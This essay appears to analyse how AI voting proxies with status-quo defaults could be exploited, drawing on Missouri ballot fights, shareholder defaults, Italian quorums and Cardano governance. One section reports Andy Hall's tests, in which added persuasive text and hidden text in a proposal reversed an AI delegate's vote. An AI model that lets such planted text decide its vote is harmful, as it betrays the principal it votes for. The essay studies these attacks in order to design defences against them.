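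Missouri Republicans combined abortion and transgender medical care in one ballot proposal to appeal to voters. In KJZZ's *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* (2026), the state auditor, Scott Fitzpatrick, calls abortion "closer to a 50/50 issue" and transgender medical care "probably more like an 80/20 issue". Many of the supporters' advertisements didn't mention abortion. The appeals court allowed the combination because both parts concerned reproductive health care, since transgender medical treatments can affect a person's ability to have children.

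The measure also had the same name as the 2024 amendment it would repeal. A proxy that remembered its principal supporting "Amendment 3" could therefore have voted to repeal what the principal had supported.

Voters rejected the 2026 amendment. When the Associated Press called the result, "no" had 55.6 percent of the vote. This matches the table's figure for a 10 percent bloc, so on that partial count, a bloc of that size voting "yes" would have produced a tie.

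Amendment 4 is closer to what a proposer would write to exploit a status-quo proxy. It would have required any constitutional amendment that citizens propose by petition to win a majority in each of the state's eight congressional districts, as well as statewide. KCUR's *Missouri judge strips ‘ballot candy’ from plan* (2026) explains that the summary would have listed this change fourth, after points such as a ban on foreign campaign money and penalties for signature fraud, which were already in state law. Critics call such additions "ballot candy". A proxy that looked them up would have found that most of the summary described rules already in force.

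Judge Daniel Green called these points "restatements of current law" in his ruling and removed them, according to KCUR's *Missouri judge rewrites ballot language* (2026). The new summary began with the change to the majority requirement.

The rule would have given more power to a bloc of proxies voting "no" by default, because they would have needed to tip only the district where support was weakest. KCUR calculated that about 156,000 voters in one district, or 5.3 percent of the statewide vote, could have defeated an initiative.

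Voters rejected Amendment 4 in August. With more than 95 percent of votes counted, 80.3 percent were against it, according to Common Dreams' *By 60-Point Margin, Missouri Voters Reject GOP Push*. A bloc voting "yes" would have needed almost 38 percent of all votes to reverse the result.

### Default votes in companies

Shareholder votes have had a known default for decades. When people hold shares through a broker and send no voting instructions, New York Stock Exchange rules let the broker vote those shares on "routine" matters, such as approving the company's auditor. Brokers have traditionally voted with the board, so management can gain many votes if a proposal counts as routine.

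The exchange has narrowed the category over time, removing uncontested director elections in 2010 and several kinds of management-supported governance proposal in 2012. But companies still commonly ask shareholders to approve the auditor, partly because brokers' votes on that item count towards the quorum, the minimum number of shares that must take part for the meeting to be valid. This is a mild and open example of choosing a ballot item because of a default.

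In September 2025, US regulators allowed an ExxonMobil programme that automatically votes participants' shares as the board recommends. Participants can exclude contested board elections and major mergers, override any single vote, or leave.

ExxonMobil has said that individuals own nearly 40 percent of its shares and that only about a quarter of those investors usually vote. If the same proportion applies to their shares, about 30 percent of the company's shares go unvoted. Signing up a third of those would give the board a default bloc of 10 percent of all shares, and a larger percentage of the votes cast. Because the default follows the board's recommendation, the board would win those votes even when it proposes a change. Under a status-quo default, a proposer who wants change would at least have to disguise it as the status quo.

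### Andy Hall's tests of AI delegates

Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* comes closest to testing these moves on AI. In it, political scientist Andy Hall gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, instructions based on the principles of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the two firms that dominate advice on shareholder votes. He ran it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the model agreed with ISS on more than 90 percent of them, but small changes to the instructions noticeably shifted that rate.

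Hall then rewrote proposals to see whether the recommendations would change. The ISS principles made a model that was otherwise easy to sway much harder to sway. But Hall did reverse that model's recommendation on a proposal that Disney report figures on its diversity programmes. Like ISS, the model had opposed this as interference in daily management. Hall kept the request to Disney the same but added a section claiming that the subject was a priority for institutional investors and that large asset managers had supported such ideas, and the model then recommended a "yes".

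In a separate test, Hall briefed a delegate on his own views, then reversed its vote by hiding text in a proposal. He says newer models often detect this attack.

This is an informal experiment, and Hall doesn't report how many of his rewrites worked. He also concedes that the added section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. The models are now old, and neither delegate had a status-quo default. A status-quo rule might resist this kind of persuasion, because the support of large investors is irrelevant to whether a proposal changes anything. False claims about the present, such as that Disney already publishes most of the figures, seem more dangerous, but Hall didn't test them.

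He expects proposers to learn quickly, and imagines a California campaign in 2028 that tests the text of a housing measure on the major models before filing it. He also worries that a few systems could come to control most proxy votes, in which case a proposer would have to study only those.

### Courts, opponents and small blocs

One reply is that courts already police misleading wording. *Missouri courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language* (Hancock, 2026) describes judges increasingly finding that official summaries don't tell voters what measures would do, while Republicans accuse the courts of overstepping. KCUR's *Missouri appeals court rewrites ballot language for congressional map referendum* (2026) reports that the secretary of state first described the 2022 map as an "existing gerrymandered congressional plan that protects incumbent politicians". A trial judge removed the insults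 and the word "existing". The appeals court restored "existing" without deciding which map was in force, and the restored word helped any proxy trying to identify the status quo.

Courts provide this protection only when somebody sues, and they can be slow. According to KCUR's *Missouri appeals court rewrites Amendment 5 language* (2026), judges ordered that measure's summary to mention new sales-tax powers four days before the deadline for changing the ballot. Courts also usually correct only the summary, not the measure itself. The existing rules stayed in the text of Amendment 4, where a proxy reading the whole measure would still have found them.

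Legislators can also try to limit the courts' power to rewrite ballot summaries. In 2025, Missouri's legislature passed a law that gave the secretary of state three chances to revise a summary before a judge could rewrite it. The state's highest court struck down the law in January 2026. KBIA's *Missouri Supreme Court strikes down law passed to keep politicians in control* (2026) reports that the court did so because the bill had strayed from its original purpose during its passage. Lawmakers could therefore pass the same limits again in a separate bill.

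A measure can still pass with a clear summary. In 2020 the Missouri appeals court rewrote a summary that did not mention that the measure would abolish the post of nonpartisan redistricting official, which voters had created two years earlier. The measure passed anyway, and supporters of the original reform complained that some voters had been "duped", according to Associated Press' *Missouri voters dump never-used redistricting reforms* (2020). They may be right, or voters may have understood the change and wanted it.

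Courts ask whether ballot wording would mislead voters, so they would probably uphold a sentence that people understand, even if it reliably makes a particular model answer "yes".

Opponents can use the same moves, but the proposer writes the measure, and opponents mostly have to respond with a campaign. Opponents of Amendment 3 received more than $26 million in large donations in 2026, while its supporters received about $6.7 million. Advertising on that scale can persuade people, but it doesn't affect a default bloc unless it gets principals to instruct their proxies.

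Opponents can also change the rules for proposers. Amendment 6, which Missouri petitioners put on the November ballot, requires 80 percent of each legislative chamber to agree before lawmakers can ask voters to change a citizen initiative. Unless a court narrows this rule, a repeal like Amendment 3 would now be much harder to put to a vote. But the rule restricts only legislators. If both sides learn to write for the proxies, the default votes will go to whichever side does it better, largely regardless of which option is the status quo.

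A proposer gains little from a known default while few voters use it. Only 2 percent of eligible investors joined Vanguard's voting pilot, and a bloc that size, worth about 2 points, wouldn't have changed any of the Missouri results described here, including the 51.6 percent vote in 2024. But that pilot required people to sign up and pick a policy, and a default that comes with a popular assistant could spread much faster. Hall and two colleagues estimate that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT for political advice, though asking for advice is very different from handing over a vote. If proxies with the same default ever cast one vote in five, they would have slightly more than the 19.4 percent needed to reverse Missouri's map vote.

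## Deciding what the proxy does when the status quo stays unclear

Several of the ways a proposer can exploit a known default work for only one of the three baselines. A proxy that checks all three will notice some of these tricks because its answers will differ. The proposed rule below therefore combines the earlier steps, though nobody has tested it.

1. Find out which law is in force and what each answer on the ballot would do.
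2. Write down which option keeps the status quo under current policy, current law and reversion. Enter "unclear" if a court has yet to decide, and "none" if no option keeps things as they are.
3. If all three entries name the same option, vote for it. (Votes that need a minimum turnout are an exception, explained below.)
4. If they don't, follow any instruction the principal has given for this kind of measure. If there isn't one, ask. If no answer arrives before the deadline, leave the question blank.

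The table applies the rule to five invented measures, for a principal who has given no further instructions.

| Measure | Current policy | Current law | Reversion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall the city ban petrol leaf blowers?" The city has no ban. | No | No | No | Vote no |
| "Shall the new parking law take effect?" A petition suspended the law before it began. | No | No | No | Vote no |
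| "Shall the library tax continue for five years?" The tax ends in a month. | Yes | No | No | Ask, or leave blank |
| "Shall voters reject the law closing two fire stations?" A petition suspended the law, and both stations are open. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vote yes |
| "Should the market move to the square, the car park or the riverside?" The present site isn't listed. | None | None | None, since one of the three must win | Ask, or leave blank |

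A proxy that always votes no would vote to close the fire stations. On the market question, everyone agrees what the status quo is, but nobody can vote for it. The Council of Europe's guidelines on referendums say that a ballot with several options should let people vote for the status quo, so ballots without that option should be rare where officials follow the guidelines.

Two of the three baselines give "no" on the library tax, but the proxy shouldn't settle it by majority. Current law and reversion nearly always agree about an expiring law, so a majority rule would in practice let every temporary law lapse, without telling the principal that the designer had made that choice.

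A proposer can still gain by making the baselines disagree. If the proxies leave the question blank, the measure avoids their "no" votes but doesn't get their "yes" votes. Leaving it blank therefore halves what the proposer can gain, whatever the size of the default bloc.

### Four ways to handle a disagreement

| Action | Principal's time | Bias | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
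| Ask one question | Perhaps a minute per unclear measure | The wording may steer the answer | Fill the ballot with unclear measures until people stop answering |
| Abstain | None | None under a simple majority, but towards reversion if turnout counts | Make a measure unclear to silence the bloc |
| Infer from stated values | Whatever it takes to state them | Towards the model's own views if the principal has said little | Word the measure to match popular values |
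| Follow a baseline fixed in advance | One choice at setup | Towards renewal under current policy, towards expiry under the other two | Write the measure for that baseline |

Asking the principal is the best of these options when the principal will answer. The question should name the outcomes and leave out "yes", "no" and "status quo", since status-quo wording alone moved support by several points in the survey experiments described earlier. For the library tax, the proxy could ask, "The library tax costs you about $40 a year. After next month, should it continue or end?" If 5 percent of the items on a 300-item ballot were unclear, the proxy would have to ask 15 such questions, and many people would probably give up before the last one.

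Inference looks cheaper, but it works worst for the people who need a default. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model an AI representative that starts with an assumption $\mu_G$ about what people in general want. Its user really wants $\theta$ and reveals an amount $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. On average, the representative then acts on

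$$E[\theta']=\lambda(\alpha)\,\theta+[1-\lambda(\alpha)]\,\mu_G$$

where the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the user reveals more. A user who reveals nothing gets the AI's assumption.

Revealing more also costs more effort. In a group of two where the other person reveals nothing, the user starts to reveal something only if

$$(\theta-\mu_G)^2 > p$$

where $p$ is the cost of the first bit of effort divided by the accuracy it buys. Extending the same calculation to a group of $n$ people raises the threshold to $np/2$, because each person has less influence on the result. In a town of 10,000 voters, it is 5,000 times as high as in a pair. Real people vote in large elections despite similar arithmetic, so the model probably exaggerates how little they would reveal. But it does suggest that a proxy inferring the wishes of a silent principal would mostly be voting for its own assumption.

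The principal could also name a person or group to follow on unclear measures. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting (2024)* studies this arrangement for voters who have views on only a few of many issues. Candidates publish their positions, and each voter either delegates to one or votes directly. The paper identifies when delegating could produce a better result for the voters as a whole. Delegating would spare the principal repeated questions, but it gives real power to whoever the principal names.

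A baseline fixed in advance is most useful when the principal picked it after seeing an example. If the designer picked it, the proxy still relies on a guess made in advance.

### Why a blank vote isn't neutral under a quorum

On 8 and 9 June 2025, Italians voted on five proposals to repeal parts of existing laws. Four concerned employment, and the fifth would have let adults from outside the EU apply for citizenship after living in Italy for five years instead of ten. A "yes" vote was a vote for change on all five, so "no" was the status-quo vote under every baseline.

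A repeal counts only if more than half of all eligible voters take part. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum open ballot box voting today until 11pm and tomorrow until 3pm* reported that turnout within Italy was 30.6 percent. More than 85 percent of those who voted supported each employment repeal, and about 65 percent supported the citizenship repeal. All five repeals failed, and the ten-year rule stayed in force, as EuMigrLab's *Referendum on Citizenship* notes.

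Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's allies had urged supporters to stay away. She entered a polling station but didn't cast a ballot, according to Africanews' *Italy's referendum on citizenship and labour laws fails due to low turnout* (2025). Many of the people who stayed at home probably weren't boycotting the vote, but their absence had the same effect as a boycott. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* lists lack of interest in the questions among the likely reasons for the low turnout.

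Suppose 450 of a town's 1,000 eligible voters vote directly, and another 100 leave the question to status-quo proxies. The table compares what happens if those proxies abstain or vote no, with and without a rule that more than half of eligible voters must take part.

| Direct votes | Rule | 100 proxies abstain | 100 proxies vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 yes, 200 no | Simple majority | Passes, 250 to 200 | Fails, 250 to 300 |
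| 250 yes, 200 no | Majority and quorum | Fails, turnout 450 | Fails, 250 to 300 |
| 300 yes, 150 no | Simple majority | Passes, 300 to 150 | Passes, 300 to 250 |
| 300 yes, 150 no | Majority and quorum | Fails, turnout 450 | Passes, 300 to 250 on a turnout of 550 |

In the last row, the proxies bring about the change they voted against. In general, let $E$ be the number of eligible voters, $T$ the number who vote directly, $Y$ and $N$ their yes and no votes, and $k$ the number of default "no" votes. Those votes backfire when

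$$T \le \frac{E}{2} < T+k \quad\text{and}\quad Y > N+k$$

Something close to this happened in Italy in April 1999. A proposal to change the electoral law won 21.2 million votes to 2.0 million but failed because turnout was 49.6 percent, about 207,000 voters short of the quorum. If 210,000 status-quo proxies had voted no on behalf of people who stayed at home, the proposal would have passed. Astrid (2025), an analysis of the 2025 vote, concludes that the 1999 result showed how a small amount of strategic abstention, added to the ordinary kind, can block a referendum. In 2025 turnout was so low that reaching the quorum would have taken more than ten million extra votes.

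The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends against turnout quorums for this reason in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*. In its example, 48 percent of the electorate supports a proposal, 5 percent opposes it and 47 percent doesn't intend to vote. The opponents would lose heavily if they voted, because turnout would reach 53 percent, but they can defeat the proposal by staying at home, which keeps turnout at 48 percent, below the quorum.

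A status-quo proxy should therefore check for a quorum before it votes. If its three baselines agree and turnout looks likely to miss the quorum without its vote, staying away protects the status quo better than voting no. But staying away is a boycott, and a principal who accepted "vote for the status quo" may not have agreed to one. The designer could ask at setup, "If a proposal needs a minimum turnout, may I stay away to help keep things as they are?" Staying away must mean casting no ballot at all, because blank ballots can count towards turnout, as they do in Italy.

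The quorum matters even more when the baselines disagree. If the library tax needed a minimum turnout to continue, each abstention would make it more likely to end. A proxy that abstained would in effect be using the reversion baseline while telling its principal that it had taken no side. Voting at random doesn't solve this, because it raises turnout and so helps meet the quorum. The proxy should press harder for an answer and warn the principal that not answering makes the tax more likely to end.

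### Cardano's predefined votes

The blockchain network Cardano already uses default votes. Its members have voting power in proportion to how much of its currency, ada, they hold. They usually delegate that power to a representative, but under Cardano's *A First Step Towards On-Chain Decentralized Governance* they can also choose one of two predefined options, which the network's software applies without anyone casting a vote.

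The first is "abstain", which removes the holder's ada from the total used to calculate the result. The second is "no confidence", for people who distrust the committee that checks whether proposals fit Cardano's constitution. It counts as a "yes" on a motion to remove that committee and a "no" on everything else.

Polarity made that exception necessary, because a plain "always no" would have protected the committee from the motion its critics wanted to pass. The designers could write the exception in one line because Cardano has only seven types of proposal, and the software labels each proposal with its type. A city ballot has no such label, so a proxy has to work out the polarity itself.

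The exception may also be too narrow. "No confidence" still counts as a "no" on proposals to appoint a new committee, so a holder who uses it votes to remove the old committee and then against any replacement, even though most other decisions have to wait until a new committee is in place. Someone who dislikes the present members but wants the system to keep working would do better to choose a representative.

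Cardano also distinguishes between kinds of silence. Ada whose owner has never registered it for voting has no effect on the result, but if a representative fails to vote, the ada delegated to them counts as a "no". (A representative who stays inactive for long enough drops out of the total.) Amending the constitution requires 67 percent of representatives' voting power, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026). Suppose 62 million ada vote yes, 28 million vote no, and 10 million belong to people with no opinion. If those people chose "abstain", the amendment passes with 62 out of 90, or 68.9 percent. If they delegated to a representative who didn't vote, it fails with 62 percent.

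Users may not realise what they are choosing when they set their ada to "always abstain". Cardano's *Delegate your voice*, the page where they choose, says this ada "counts toward turnout but never picks a side". *Cardano CIP-1694 explained*, from the network's member organisation, Intersect, describes the same option as a way to opt out of decision-making. Both can be true if "turnout" means the share of ada delegated to something. But a reader who knows about Italy's quorum could conclude from the first description that abstaining helps a proposal reach a threshold, which it doesn't.

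Some people may have picked "abstain" for reasons unrelated to any proposal. Cardano doesn't let holders withdraw certain rewards until they have delegated their vote, and choosing "abstain" is enough to unlock them. An AI proxy that made users choose a default before its other features worked would get the same kind of weak consent.

### Publishing, hiding or randomising the default

Cardano's defaults are public, including how much ada is behind each one, so anyone can see in advance what the software will do. A proposer can also see exactly how many votes to plan for.

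Publishing is still the better policy for a voting proxy, since its principals need to see the rule anyway. ADAvault's *Cardano Updates*, from an operator that votes with other people's ada, describes a plan to publish fixed voting principles and change them only after a long notice period. The notice period matters as much as the publication, because a published default doesn't protect anyone if the company can change it a week before an election.

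Hiding the rule probably wouldn't work for long anyway. A proposer could install the proxy, say nothing about their views, and show it draft measures until they worked out the rule. The company's staff would also know the rule from the start and could tell others.

Randomising seems to let the proxy be open about its rule without letting proposers exploit it, since they can't word a measure to win a coin toss, but it can still change the result. If 10,000 proxies each toss their own coin, the margin between their yes and no votes will usually be 100 votes or less. That is close to abstaining under a simple majority, but not under other rules. Suppose a measure needs 60 percent and wins 61 percent of 90,000 direct votes. Adding 5,000 random votes to each side brings it down to 59.9 percent, and it fails. If all the proxies share a single coin toss, the result is much worse, because chance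 puts all 10,000 votes on the same side.

The operator could reasonably withhold the number of people using each default until after the vote. This would make planning harder for a proposer without hiding anything from principals about their own votes. But the operator would still know the numbers and could sell them. Capping the size of any one bloc would make that information less valuable. The Council of Europe's guidelines already call for strict rules on proxy voting and a limit on how many proxies one voter may hold, though they were written for human proxies.

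### What the proxy should record

An auditor who sees only a list of votes can't tell a correct status-quo vote from a lucky one. Cardano's vote format is a useful starting point, since each vote identifies the proposal, gives the decision, and can include a link to a document explaining the reasons. The link comes with a hash, a short code computed from the document that will no longer match if anyone edits it. Credential Manager's *Voting on Governance Actions* describes a procedure for constitutional committee members that calls for the proposal's identifier, a link to a rationale in a standard format, and the decision.

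A voting proxy should keep its own dated copy of every source, because linked pages change and disappear. The network's software doesn't check that the link works or that the hash matches. In Missouri, a record from August 2026 that cited only "the secretary of state's website" would have been almost useless by November.

Here is a possible record for the library tax, this time for a principal who had chosen a baseline at setup.

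| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Sources and date | City ordinance and official ballot explanation, both read and saved on 2 May |
| Law in force | Tax applies until 31 May; no petition or court case found |
| Effect of "yes" | Tax continues at the same rate for five years |
| Effect of "no" | Tax ends on 31 May |
| Status quo under each baseline | Current policy: yes. Current law: no. Reversion: no |
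| Baseline used | Current policy, which the principal chose on 10 January after seeing an example |
| Turnout rule | None |
| Reason for the vote | The principal asked to keep temporary taxes at their present rate |
| Vote | Yes, on 4 May |

Before it votes, the proxy should fill in every entry in the record except the last. If a language model writes its reason after voting, it can give a plausible explanation for a vote it chose for another reason, such as a bias towards the word "yes". The record should also name the model and its version, so that an auditor who finds one misreading can look for others like it.

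In public elections, a complete record conflicts with the secret ballot. Under the Council of Europe's guidelines, secrecy is a duty as well as a right, partly because voters who can prove how they voted can sell their votes or be pressured over them. The proxy can reduce the problem by splitting the record. The sources, the legal effects and the status quo under each baseline are the same for every principal, so the operator can publish them before the election, in time for someone to point out mistakes. The principal's instructions, the reason and the vote should stay private. The list of people who use the default should also stay private, because anyone with that list and the published part of the record could work out how most of them voted.
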